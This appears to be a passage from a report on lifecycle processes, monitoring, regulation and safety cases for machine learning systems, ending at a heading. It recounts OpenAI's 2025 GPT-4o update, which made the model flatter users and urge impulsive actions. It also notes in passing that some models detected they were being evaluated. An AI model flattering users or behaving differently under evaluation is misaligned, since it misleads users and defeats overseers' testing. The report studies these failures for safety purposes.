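The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recently asked practitioners what makes monitoring hard. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports on three workshops in April and May 2025 and a review of 87 papers. The workshops drew 33, 26 and 157 people from federal agencies, companies, universities and civil society. Those figures add up to 216, although the paper also gives the total as more than 250. Two reviewers sorted the attendees' statements by the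 kind of monitoring they concerned: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance or large-scale impacts.

Attendees raised drift under functionality, asking how to detect that a model has become stale. They wanted baselines with set deviations that would trigger a review. They complained that reliable labels were lacking and that tracking performance over long periods took effort. One attendee asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" Attendees also asked who should do the monitoring, how often to re-evaluate a model, and who is responsible for fixing an incident.

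The workshops are good evidence of what experts find difficult, but not of how common each difficulty is. The attendees were not a random sample, and nobody counted how many organisations monitor their models or have given someone the power to withdraw them. Neither the workshops nor the ING interviews by Haakman and colleagues measured how quickly models decay.

In medicine, official incident records do little to fill that gap. By June 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared or authorised more than 1,500 devices that use machine learning. *AEGIS*, a 2026 proposal for overseeing medical AI that changes over time, points out that the FDA's database of adverse events cannot capture gradual degradation because it is not a reportable event. If a program goes from missing ten tumours in a hundred to missing fifteen, each extra miss looks like an ordinary mistake, and only someone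 who counts all the misses will notice the trend. A lack of reports is therefore weak evidence that these devices still work as well as they did at launch.

### When the provider changes the model

A general-purpose model can behave differently from one day to the next, even if users send the same requests, because the provider may have updated it or edited the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation. People also find new uses that nobody tested.

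In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, because the update had made the model sycophantic. It flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals, the scores that steer a model's training. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

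Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but its release process included no test for it, and the company decided to trust the users' reactions over the testers' doubts. The A/B test was badly suited to finding sycophancy because it measured success partly by thumbs-up ratings, which had probably helped to cause the problem.

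The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. OpenAI monitored usage and feedback over the next two days, and by Sunday it was clear the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI thus had people monitoring the model, the authority to act and an earlier version to restore, and it reversed the update about five days after the rollout began. It had no sycophancy score that could have blocked the release, and OpenAI mentions no preset threshold for a rollback in its account. Afterwards it promised to add sycophancy tests and to let problems such as deception or a bad personality block a launch, even when the evidence is only qualitative. These details come from OpenAI's own account, which does not quantify how much more sycophantic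 the model became or how many people it harmed.

The model itself had changed, so none of the three kinds of drift describes this failure well. But a shift in use made the failure more dangerous. OpenAI noted that people were relying on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier.

A company that builds on another firm's model can detect such changes by running a fixed set of requests every day. Suppose the bank uses a general-purpose model to answer questions about blocked cards, and the model normally answers 95% of the bank's 200 test questions acceptably. If that share falls to 85% overnight, the drop is very unlikely to be due to chance. The bank also needs to look at real conversations, because a fixed set cannot reveal new uses and, as Rao and colleagues note, some models have detected that they were being evaluated. Reading customers' conversations raises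 privacy problems.

Grading hundreds of answers by hand is slow, so teams often use another language model as a judge. But the judge can drift too. If its provider updates it, grades may fall even though the model under test hasn't changed. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) mentions methods for distinguishing changes in the judge from changes in the model, but warns that the evidence for them comes mostly from preprints. A simple check the bank can use is to have the judge regrade old answers that people have already marked, since a shift in those grades means the judge has changed.

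### Turning an alarm into a decision

Monitoring becomes a safety checkpoint when it has an owner, a trigger, a rollback route and a re-test. CRISP-DM's monitoring plan, for example, covers triggers but does not require an owner. At the bank, the difference might look like this:

| Part | Monitoring only | Safety checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | The data science team receives a weekly email | The head of fraud operations can switch the model off without asking the sales department |
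| Trigger | Staff discuss any worrying fall | Recall is below 82% after one month, which corresponds to 70% once all reports are in |
| Rollback route | A copy of the old model is in an archive | Staff practise switching to the fallback every quarter |
| Re-test | The team relaunches the model when its figures improve | The repaired model must pass tests on the saved disguised payments and on recent frauds |

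Whether a rollback works depends on the cause of the problem. Restoring the previous version worked for ChatGPT because the update had caused the trouble. It probably wouldn't help the bank against a new fraud tactic, since the older model wasn't trained on it either. The bank needs a different fallback, such as a lower threshold or a rule that sends repeated small purchases to an investigator.

Switching a model off can also make things worse. If the bank's old rules catch only 60% of fraud, a model with 68% recall is the better choice while the team repairs it. The owner therefore needs to know how well the fallback performs before setting the trigger. Some developers cannot withdraw their model because they have published its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and anyone can keep a copy. One NIST workshop attendee called such models "harder to monitor and impossible to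 retract".

Teams can limit the damage from a bad update by releasing it gradually. *AI-enabled cardiovascular devices*, a 2026 guide, describes the usual sequence in hospitals. Staff log the change, test it before release and again on site, and introduce it to a small part of the hospital first. They then monitor it more closely and extend it to everyone, having already decided what would justify a rollback.

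### Change plans for medical devices

American medical regulation has a formal version of this procedure. A company that significantly changes an authorised device normally has to make a new submission to the FDA, which gives it a reason not to update an ageing model. A law of December 2022, now in the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs § 360e–4*, lets the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device, and changes that follow the plan need no new submission. The FDA explained what a plan should contain in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), and issued the current edition in August 2025.

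A plan has three parts. The description of modifications lists the specific changes the company intends to make. The modification protocol sets out how it will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together.

The 2024 edition lists drift as one possible trigger for retraining. The company should use test data that the developers have not had access to and set acceptance criteria in advance. If a modified device misses those criteria and the company cannot trace the failure to a cause outside the plan, it must commit to recording the failure and not releasing the change. The guidance is not binding, but departing from an approved plan can make the product unlawful to sell, and the FDA can seize it.

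One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that sounds an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable. The company wants to retrain it to give fewer false alarms. Suppose the original version detects 90% of these episodes and the plan allows a loss of at most two percentage points. The company can release the new version if tests show significantly fewer false alarms and rule out a larger loss of sensitivity. If the retrained model also predicts instability before it begins, the company needs a new submission to advertise that, because the plan contained no method for testing predictions.

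The requirement to assess changes together would have been relevant to GPT-4o, whose changes each seemed beneficial on their own. It would not have guaranteed a better outcome, because a company can only set criteria for behaviour it has thought to measure.

These plans are stricter about new versions than about the version already in use. The 2024 edition of the guidance asks companies to consider how they will monitor a device's performance and respond to unexpected deficiencies, and whether they have criteria for returning to an earlier version. The FDA sets no level at which a company must withdraw a device. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* points out that the guidance also sets no validation thresholds for language models used as judges. Few devices had a plan at first. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found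 that 28 of the 168 devices authorised in 2024 (16.7%) had one.

IMVARIA has used its plan to update Fibresolve, which analyses chest scans to help diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The new version also uses each patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and the system runs the old model when that information is missing. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) reports the company's own test of both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease.

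The plan allowed the new version to be at most ten percentage points worse than the old one. Sensitivity, the medical term for recall, rose from 41.0% to 44.6%, with three more patients correctly identified as having the disease. Specificity, the share of patients without the disease whom it correctly rules out, rose from 86.6% to 88.0%. The confidence interval for the change in sensitivity was −1.2 to +9.1 points, so the new version passed, but the study does not establish that it is better.

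The margin was so generous that, in a large enough study, a version that found 32% of cases instead of 41% could have passed. The patients came from registries and trials that ran between 2005 and 2018. Comparing the two versions on their scans can show that the new one is no worse than the old one, but not whether either works as well on the patients and scanners of 2026.

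## What do revised lifecycle models and standards add?

The FDA can hold a device company to a written plan for changing its model. Teams in most other industries have to choose their own procedure, usually a revised version of CRISP-DM or a general standard. The revised models add a separate monitoring phase, with triggers and a fallback, but contain little about attackers. European law will go further by requiring companies to protect high-risk systems against attacks, test them against preset thresholds and monitor them in use. The main duties now start in December 2027 instead of August 2026. There is hardly any evidence on whether these models and rules make systems safer.

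### CRISP-ML(Q)

*Towards CRISP-ML(Q)* (Studer, Bui and colleagues, 2020) presents the best-known revision, which adapts CRISP-DM to models that stay in service for years. Four of the seven researchers worked at Mercedes-Benz, whose parent company had helped to write CRISP-DM. The researchers objected that CRISP-DM was designed for finding patterns in data rather than for running a model in a changing environment, and that it lacked quality assurance, meaning ways to check that a team has done each task well. The Q in the new name stands for quality.

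CRISP-ML(Q) also has six phases, but it merges business understanding with data understanding and adds a final phase for monitoring and maintenance. It merges the first two because, in industry, teams often have to change the goal to suit the available data. For example, the bank might plan to predict which merchants are dishonest and then discover that its labels come from the merchants themselves.

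In the merged phase, the team sets success criteria for the business, the model and the project's economics. Studer and colleagues give the example of a factory whose manual quality check has a failure rate of 3%. The business criterion is a failure rate below 3%, which they translate into a model accuracy above 97%. Accuracy is a poor target here, as it was for the bank's fraud model, because a model that passes every part would meet it if only 2% of the parts were faulty. Studer and colleagues mention that data scientists might also optimise the share of faulty parts caught, but they don't make this a minimum requirement. The team should also check whether it has enough data, and end or suspend the project if it doesn't.

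The main innovation is a loop that the team applies to every task:

1. State the requirements and constraints for the phase.
2. Choose the steps and tasks that will meet them.
3. Identify what could go wrong in each task.
4. If a risk is not acceptable, choose a method to reduce it, and repeat until it is.

Suppose some of the bank's payment records lack a country. The team plans to fill the gaps with estimates, which could mislead the model. To reduce that risk, it fills the gaps in several ways and compares the resulting models. CRISP-DM lists risks in one task near the start, so this loop gives a team many more chances to notice a problem.

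However, the loop covers much the same kind of risk as that list. Studer and colleagues limit it to risks to the application's efficiency and success, so it can still leave out harm to customers.

### Six measures and one sentence about attackers

During modelling, the team compares candidate models on at least six measures. Studer and colleagues add that the team may also have to assess fairness or trust.

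| Measure | What the team assesses | Question for the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Results on unseen data | Does the model still catch 80% of frauds? |
| Robustness | Resilience to inconsistent inputs and technical failures | What happens if the country is missing? |
| Scalability | Ability to handle large volumes of data | Can it score every payment in December? |
| Explainability | Whether people can understand its outputs | Can an investigator see why it flagged a payment? |
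| Model complexity | Whether its capacity suits the data | Would a simpler model do as well? |
| Resource demand | What it needs in order to run | Can the bank's own servers run it? |

This definition of robustness does not mention attackers, but Studer and colleagues consider them in the evaluation phase. They warn that a model may fail on noisy or wrong inputs, or on inputs designed to fool it. They suggest adding noise or false values to the data, proving mathematically how the model behaves, or validating it on historical data.

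Random noise is a weak substitute for an attacker. If the bank's testers vary each amount by up to 10%, a fraudulent purchase of £300 becomes anything from £270 to £330. It never becomes the £40 purchase that a thief would try, so a model could pass this test and still miss half of the disguised payments. Historical data contain only tricks that attackers have already used. The task also lacks a pass mark. The model's robustness should match the claims in the list of six measures, but that list specifies no levels of robustness, so the team has to set one itself.

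The rest of the evaluation phase is stronger than that of CRISP-DM. The team keeps a final test set that it never shares with any partner, and preferably has different people collect the training and test data. It also examines results for separate classes and periods, since a good average can hide poor results in one of them. Domain and machine learning experts then decide together whether to deploy the model. If the model fails the success criteria or is not robust enough, they can return to an earlier phase or stop the project. CRISP-DM does not list stopping as an outcome.

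### Rollout, fallback and maintenance

In CRISP-ML(Q), the team deploys a model in stages, repeating the evaluation as conditions come closer to real use. It also prepares a fallback, such as an earlier version, a simple baseline or a set of rules. Another safeguard is a "safety cage", software that limits what the model can do. The bank could use one to cap the number of cards the model may block in an hour, so that a faulty update could not block thousands of customers' cards before anyone noticed.

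Studer and colleagues write that a model's performance declines in use because the data change, the hardware ages, or somebody updates a connected system, for instance by changing the unit of a measurement. In their lifecycle model, the team therefore compares incoming data and predictions with the training data, and measures performance directly where it knows the right answers. It considers an update if the inputs change significantly, if anomalies reach a set number, or if performance falls to a set minimum. Every updated model must pass a new evaluation before release.

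They also warn about feedback loops, in which a model influences the data later used to train it. If the bank's model blocks a genuine payment and nobody corrects the label, the next model may learn that such payments are fraudulent.

This phase supplies a trigger, a rollback route and a re-test, which are three of the four parts that turn monitoring into a safety checkpoint. It lacks the fourth, a named owner. The decision to update also depends on comparing the cost of an update with the cost of wrong predictions, and a bank may leave out the costs to its customers.

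| | Named? | Record? | Criterion? | Can failure stop the work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling | No, only risks to the application | Ranked risks | None for threats | Only if the team happens to list the threat |
| Adversarial evaluation | Yes, in one sentence | Documented evaluation results | Left to the team | Yes, the team can go back or stop |
| Monitoring for drift | Yes, as a full phase | Yes, for performance | Yes, at levels the team sets | Yes, through a fallback, but nobody owns the decision |

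Studer and colleagues say they did not design CRISP-ML(Q) for safety-critical or safety-relevant systems, which they leave to future work. A carmaker should therefore not treat it as sufficient for a pedestrian detector. Safety engineers have developed methods for these systems, such as AMLAS, which guides a team in building a safety case for a machine learning component.

### FIN-DM

A general model like CRISP-ML(Q) leaves each industry to add its own rules. For finance, Plotnikova did this in FIN-DM, which extends CRISP-DM with tasks based on two literature reviews and the 18 gaps that staff at the Northern European bank had reported. A requirements phase and a compliance phase run alongside the whole project, and another phase follows deployment. The compliance work has three strands:

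- **Privacy.** The team establishes its purpose and legal grounds for using personal data, removes data it doesn't need and disguises people's identities where possible.
- **Ethics.** The team writes down at the start how the model might discriminate, tests those scenarios during modelling and corrects any bias it finds. It might check whether a loan applicant would get the same answer as a member of a different group.
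- **Model risk.** This is the danger of financial, reputational or regulatory damage from wrong or misused outputs. The team tests its own work, and reviewers from outside the project check the requirements, data, methods, prototype and final implementation.

The outside reviewers make FIN-DM more like ING's risk assessment than like the original CRISP-DM. The ethics strand also resembles a threat model, since the team imagines a specific harm and then tests for it. The same procedure would work for a thief who disguises payments, but none of the three strands covers attackers, and neither did the 18 gaps.

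To evaluate FIN-DM, Plotnikova demonstrated it to 11 people, including five data scientists and two project managers, and interviewed each one. Eight also completed a questionnaire. On a five-point scale, they gave usefulness the highest average score and ease of use the lowest, though still above 4. The interviewees particularly liked the tasks on ethics, privacy and the period after deployment. They made 51 distinct suggestions for improvement, 11 of which Plotnikova classed as major or critical.

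These scores show that the participants liked the idea. Most of them worked at the institution whose problems FIN-DM was meant to solve, and some had helped identify those problems. They were also judging a demonstration, and Plotnikova acknowledges that FIN-DM still needs a trial in real projects. One data scientist feared that with too many checklists, documents and meetings "we move far away from a lean process".

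### Extensions for language models and agents

Recent process models offer less for language models than readers might expect. None of the 18 approaches reviewed by Trabelsi and colleagues is specifically for language models or for agents, which are models that carry out tasks step by step with software tools. The review looked for methods that start from a business problem, so it may have missed some that are. It includes MAISTRO, a 2025 process that concentrates on ethics and bias, and rates it highly for evaluation criteria and deployment. However, MAISTRO's developers had tried it only on an academic case, a category that covers invented and simulated projects. SecMLOps, from January 2026, has a worked security analysis and experiments, but on a pedestrian detector.

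CRISP-ML(Q) is hard to apply to a language model that a company rents from a provider. The company usually can't compare live inputs with the training data, because it has never seen that data. It also has little control over the modelling phase, and the provider may replace the model at short notice. The safety cage and the fallback transfer best. If the bank lets an agent refund disputed payments, it can cap each refund at £50 and send larger ones to an employee, whichever model the agent uses.

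Standards bodies are working on testing. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* describes a standard for repeatable tests of AI systems, including tests of how well a model withstands concept drift. Other parts of the series cover red teaming and prompt-based generative systems. Splitting the series this way could help teams that need only some of the tests, but a team that reads only the general part may not learn how to imitate an attacker.

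### ISO/IEC 5338 and the NIST framework

ISO/IEC 5338 is the international standard for the lifecycle of AI systems. According to the AI Standards Hub, it appeared on 20 December 2023 and builds on two older standards, ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288 for systems and 12207 for software. A company that already follows the older standards can keep most of its procedures and make changes only where AI behaves differently.

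iTeh Standards' *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system life cycle processes* gives examples of the new processes, such as data engineering and continuous validation, which means checking repeatedly that a system still does its job. The standard also adapts older processes to problems such as drift. It covers operation, maintenance and disposal, so retirement has a place here, unlike in the practice that researchers saw at ING.

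Software Improvement Group's *ISO 5338* lists risk management and quality assurance among the management processes, separate from the technical steps. This grouping suits recurring work such as threat modelling. The standard also applies to organisations that buy AI systems. As a process standard, it describes the work an organisation should do, but the organisation sets its own pass criteria.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide first published in January 2023, organises the work by function instead of phase. "Govern" covers policies and responsibilities, "map" covers the setting and possible harms, "measure" covers testing, and "manage" covers the response to risks. Teams test throughout the lifecycle, checking their assumptions during design, the model during development, the complete system at deployment, and the system's behaviour and any incidents once it is in use.

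The NIST framework fills two gaps in CRISP-ML(Q). It covers harm to people and society as well as to the organisation, and it calls for clear responsibility for switching off a system that behaves in unintended ways. It also includes evaluating security and deciding whether development or deployment should go ahead. But NIST deliberately prescribes no level of acceptable risk, so the framework has all the parts of a checkpoint except a fixed criterion. This flexibility lets a hospital and a catalogue company use the same guide, but it also means customers can learn little about a product's safety from knowing that its developer follows the framework.

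### What European law will require

The EU's AI Act turns some of this advice into legal duties for high-risk systems. These systems include those for listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices. The duties would apply to a model that decides who gets a loan but not to the bank's fraud model, because the list excludes systems for detecting financial fraud. General-purpose models have separate rules.

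The duties fall mainly on the provider, the company that develops a system and sells it or puts it into use under its own name.

| Article | What the provider must do | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Identify and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the lifecycle, and test the system before release | How much remaining risk is acceptable |
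| 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Declare the system's accuracy, control feedback loops and protect it against attacks | What level of protection is appropriate |
| 72, monitoring after release | Follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data on performance | What result should trigger a withdrawal |

The duties concern harm to people, whereas CRISP-DM and CRISP-ML(Q) mainly concern risks to the project. Under the European Commission's current text of *Article 9*, the provider must consider intended use, foreseeable misuse and anything that later monitoring reveals. The drafting is untidy, however, because the duty to adopt protective measures refers back to risks from intended use, while misuse appears in a separate step about evaluating risks. A later paragraph on reducing risks covers both steps, so the better reading is probably that protective measures must address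 misuse too.

Article 9 also requires testing against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the provider has set beforehand. These tests must show that the system meets the other requirements in the same section of the Act, including those in Article 15, which covers poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes. Together, the two articles amount to a requirement for adversarial evaluation with a preset criterion, although neither uses that term. The requirement is limited, because the Act requires defences against these attacks only "where appropriate".

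For the loan model, the provider might have testers submit applications with small false changes, such as a slightly higher income, and count how many rejections turn into approvals. The provider would have to decide before the test what share of reversals is acceptable.

Nolte and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, found shortcomings in these provisions and tried to connect their legal terms with machine learning research. Researchers use "robustness" to mean resistance to both attacks and accidental changes, and the paper notes that work on accidental changes often concerns shifts in the data. Article 15, however, puts errors and faults under robustness and attacks under cybersecurity. If a company assigns the two subjects to different departments, one could easily test for drift and the other for stolen passwords, while neither tests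 for inputs disguised to fool the model.

Under Article 72 in the European Commission's current text, monitoring must be active and systematic and let the provider judge whether the system still meets the requirements. A bank can include the necessary elements in the monitoring it already does under financial law, provided the protection is equivalent. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan.

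None of these duties has yet taken practical effect. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date for listed uses, such as credit scoring, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the date for safety components of regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The postponement covers Articles 9 and 15. It does not mention Article 72, but that article's monitoring duty seems unlikely to apply earlier, because the rules that define a high-risk system are postponed too.

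The requirements were delayed because the technical standards were late. *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, a summary by the law firm Cooley, explains that companies would otherwise have had to demonstrate compliance without finished benchmarks. This argument is reasonable because the articles don't define "appropriate" or "acceptable". But the delay also gives companies sixteen more months to release systems for the listed uses without meeting these requirements.

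High-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin may stay outside the rules for much longer, because the duties apply to them only if their design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030. A bank that launches a loan model in November 2027 therefore has a reason not to change the design, even if drift has made the model unreliable. American device makers faced a similar incentive before the FDA could approve plans for changes in advance.

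### Who uses them, and do they work?

Much of the evidence on how data mining methods are used comes from publications rather than from teams. Plotnikova found that researchers and practitioners mostly applied the methods unchanged between 1997 and 2007, and that adapted versions gradually began to replace the originals from 2008. In banking, where she found 102 relevant publications, most projects still used the methods unchanged. People who adapt a method have more reason to write about it, so adapted versions may be less common in practice than in publications.

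There is even less evidence on results. Studer and colleagues cite surveys in which 75–85% of machine learning projects fell short of their sponsors' expectations, but they report no project in which CRISP-ML(Q) improved the outcome. Trabelsi and colleagues class CRISP-ML(Q) as "not validated", one of only three approaches in that category. They also rate its coverage as strong in four of the seven stages they examined, more than for any other approach. The coverage ratings describe how fully the text covers each stage, not whether teams that follow it build better systems.

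A large bank could find out what a new process adds by introducing it in one department at a time, in random order. Better monitoring finds more faults, so counting reported faults might make the safer departments look worse. An independent check of the same number of decisions in every department would be fairer.

### Do the added tasks become paperwork?

Many practitioners, including an IT manager at ING, worry that extra tasks will produce paperwork rather than safety. The European Union cited a heavier burden than expected as one reason for amending the AI Act. If the bank retrained its fraud model every week and completed FIN-DM's four checklists each time, it would produce 208 checklists a year, and reviewers would soon stop reading them.

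The usual reply is that nobody can audit a check without a record. A tester may remember that the model did well against disguised payments, but an auditor also needs to know which version the tester used, how many payments the test included and what the target was. Records also help the team compare a new model with the old one. Catching 60% of the saved disguised payments is an improvement if the old model caught 50%, but a decline if it caught 75%.

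This reply justifies recording results and decisions, but not filling in every form. Software can log the weekly replay with the model version, score and target. People then need to write an entry only when the score misses the target or a change to the system calls for a new threat model. The bank's entry could be two sentences: "The model caught 50% of disguised payments against a target of 70%. The head of fraud operations has postponed the launch."

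## How is a safety case built alongside each development stage?

To build a safety case, engineers list the ways a system could hurt people, turn the list into requirements, and collect evidence during development that the system meets them. AMLAS, a method from the University of York, divides this work into six stages for machine learning components. The stages resemble the phases of CRISP-DM, but start from a hazard instead of a business goal. AMLAS calls for much stronger evidence before release than CRISP-DM does, but leaves most of the work after release to other guidance. Critics warn that people who write a safety case tend to look for proof of what they already believe.

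### From nuclear plants to cars

Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. After a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain required them for offshore installations too. The armed forces and the railways began using them as well. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists international standards that recommend them for road vehicles, railway electronics and radioactive waste. AI laboratories have recently adopted the idea for frontier models.

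Safety cases are part of a regulatory approach that sets goals instead of detailed rules. The company argues that its own design is safe enough, and the regulator judges the argument. Under detailed rules, the regulator would instead specify, for example, how thick a pipe must be, and an inspector would measure it. Safety cases suit machine learning because nobody yet has a trusted rulebook for building a safe neural network. However, the company that writes the argument also has the most to gain from approval.

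In safety engineering, the team starts the safety case when development starts and keeps it up to date until the system is retired.

### From a hazard to an argument

A hazard is a potential source of harm. If the bank lets its fraud model block cards automatically, one hazard is that the model blocks the only card of a customer who is abroad.

Risk combines the likelihood of harm with its severity. The model wrongly flags 3,400 genuine payments a month. If one in 100 of these errors leaves a traveller with no other way to pay, 34 people a month are stranded. Most will only be inconvenienced, but one might be unable to buy medicine, so the bank can't judge the risk by counting cases alone.

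The bank then sets a safety requirement, such as restoring at least 90% of these cards within ten minutes. If it meets this requirement, three or four people a month will still be stranded for longer. Somebody has to decide whether this residual risk is acceptable.

A safety case connects claims to evidence through an argument. Suppose a bank tests its procedure for restoring customers' cards on 1,000 customers and restores 92% of the cards in time. If all the customers were at home in Britain with good phone reception, the result is weak evidence that the procedure works for travellers. In the safety case, the bank has to explain why the result supports its claim, so a reviewer can check whether it does.

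Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, explain its main elements. A goal is a claim, a strategy is a way of dividing a goal into smaller ones, and a solution is a piece of evidence. Engineers attach the context, assumptions and justifications to the goals and strategies that depend on them. In words, a small argument for the bank might look like this:

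- **Goal 1:** The system strands no more than four travellers a month for over ten minutes.
  - **Context:** The bank's present customers and card network.
  - **Strategy:** Argue separately about how often the model strands a traveller and how quickly the bank restores the card.
  - **Goal 2:** The model strands no more than 40 travellers a month.
    - **Solution:** Results from the last three months of payments.
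  - **Goal 3:** The bank restores at least 90% of their cards within ten minutes.
    - **Assumption:** Travellers can receive text messages abroad.
    - **Solution:** Results of a trial with customers in 20 countries.

If many travellers switch off their phones abroad, Goal 3 fails, and Goal 1 fails with it. A reader can trace that dependency in the diagram much faster than in a 200-page report. Engineers often reuse arguments from earlier safety cases, which can be dangerous if an argument doesn't suit the new system. To reduce that risk, Paterson and colleagues recommend argument patterns, which are diagrams that show an argument's general structure and leave blanks for each system's details.

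### AMLAS stage by stage

The method in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) is designed mainly for models that learn from labelled examples before release, as the fraud model does. The team ends each stage by filling in an argument pattern.

| Stage | Main products | Claim they support | Nearest CRISP-DM phase |
|---|---|---|---|
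| 1. Scoping | Safety requirements for the component | The component meets these requirements in its intended setting | Business understanding |
| 2. Requirements | Measurable requirements for performance and robustness | They correctly express the safety requirements | Business understanding |
| 3. Data | Data requirements, three datasets, a log and validation results | The data are good enough to develop and check the model | Data understanding and data preparation |
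| 4. Learning | The model, a development log and internal test results | The team developed the model suitably, and it passes the internal tests | Modelling |
| 5. Verification | Independent test results or mathematical proofs | The model meets each measurable requirement | Evaluation |
| 6. Deployment | Integration test results and a log of expected errors | The component stays safe inside the whole system and in use | Deployment |

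In their 2025 version, Paterson and colleagues keep the six stages and add a worked example of a detector that finds stop signs for a self-driving car. For scoping, they start from the number of signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles, which a team could base on a careful human driver. They then consider how many signs the car will pass, how many images its camera takes and how much distance it needs to brake. The detector must find a stop sign within 80 metres in 95% of images, report a sign that isn't there in fewer than 1%, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

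The 1% limit shows why scoping has to cover the whole car. At ten images a second, the system could falsely detect a stop sign every ten seconds and still meet the limit, so the car is safe only if another component ignores isolated detections.

In the requirements stage, the team translates these limits into measures that suit machine learning. The example uses mean average precision, a score that combines missed signs, false signs and position errors, and sets a minimum of 0.90. The detector must reach this score in rain, fog, glare and darkness, and when signs are damaged or partly hidden. Hawkins and colleagues warned in 2021 against relying on a single measure, and a detector with a good combined score could still miss too many signs. The team must therefore show that a score of 0.90 satisfies all three original limits.

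The team sets requirements for the data's relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a model for detecting acute kidney failure that doctors would use on both men and women, although 93.6% of its training data came from men. In the stop-sign example, the photographs come from Germany but the car will drive in Britain, so the team has to remove irrelevant signs. Completeness is harder because the listed levels of rain, fog, glare, brightness, obstruction and damage produce 1,728 combinations, and the team needs images of every combination that can realistically occur.

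The team divides the data into three sets. Developers train models on the development data and compare them on the internal test data, but they never see the verification data. Whoever collects the verification data should have what Paterson and colleagues call an "adversarial mindset" and look for realistic cases that might make the model fail. For a driving model, this set can contain far more fog than an ordinary month of driving would.

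During the learning stage, developers record why they chose the model type, settings and training methods. If no candidate model passes the internal tests, they return to the data or the requirements.

Verification must be sufficiently independent of development, and every requirement needs at least one test or proof. For the stop-sign detector, testers might add fog until the score falls below 0.90, then compare that level with the thickest fog the car is expected to encounter. Mathematical proofs can rule out certain errors, but they don't yet scale to many of the large networks that companies use. They can also cover the wrong property. For example, a proof that a network tolerates tiny changes to the pixels of one image is little evidence that it will work in rain.

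In the deployment stage, engineers test the whole system in realistic scenarios and design it to tolerate the errors they expect. Hawkins and colleagues describe a car whose pedestrian detector is right in 80% of images and which uses the majority result from several images. With five images and independent errors, the majority would be right 94% of the time. But errors in consecutive images are often related. For example, a parked van can hide the pedestrian in all five.

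### What AMLAS leaves to others

The main objection to CRISP-DM's risk list is that it covers harm to the project rather than to people outside it. AMLAS addresses this by starting the safety case from hazards such as a car hitting a pedestrian. Its independent verification is also a stronger check than an evaluation by the team that built the model.

| | Named? | Record? | Criterion? | Can failure stop the work? |
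|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling | Partly: hazards, with attackers only in passing | Safety requirements | Acceptable risk, which the wider safety process sets | Yes, if the threat leads to a requirement |
| Adversarial evaluation | Partly: difficult but realistic conditions | Verification results and log | Yes, for each requirement | Yes, the team returns to an earlier stage |
| Monitoring for drift | Yes, as checks on inputs and assumptions | Log of erroneous behaviour | Left to the system's designers | The system must respond safely, but AMLAS names nobody to withdraw the model |

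The method takes a safety analysis of the complete system as an input. If a hazard is missing from that analysis, the team can complete all six stages correctly and still build something dangerous. York has published companion guidance for the whole system, called SACE. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Assuring Autonomy International Programme launch new guidance* presents it as the first detailed process of its kind.

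AMLAS treats security as a safety requirement only if it affects the safety of the model's output. A printed pattern that hides a pedestrian from a camera would meet that condition, but no stage includes a step for listing attackers and their methods. A team could use STRIDE to identify threats during scoping and turn the serious ones into requirements.

The largest gap in Hawkins and colleagues' approach is in operation. They want the system to check its assumptions in use, so that a car built for daylight hands control back to the driver when it gets dark. But a complete safety case also needs evidence that the component keeps behaving safely, and they refer readers elsewhere for that. The bank would still need to decide what triggers switching the model off and who is responsible for it, and it would have to repeat the deployment stage after every weekly retraining.

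Paterson and colleagues report uses of AMLAS in healthcare, cars and aerospace, and say it has informed guidance in defence. The method is mainly for traditional models such as image classifiers, not for large language models.

### SMIRK, a worked case

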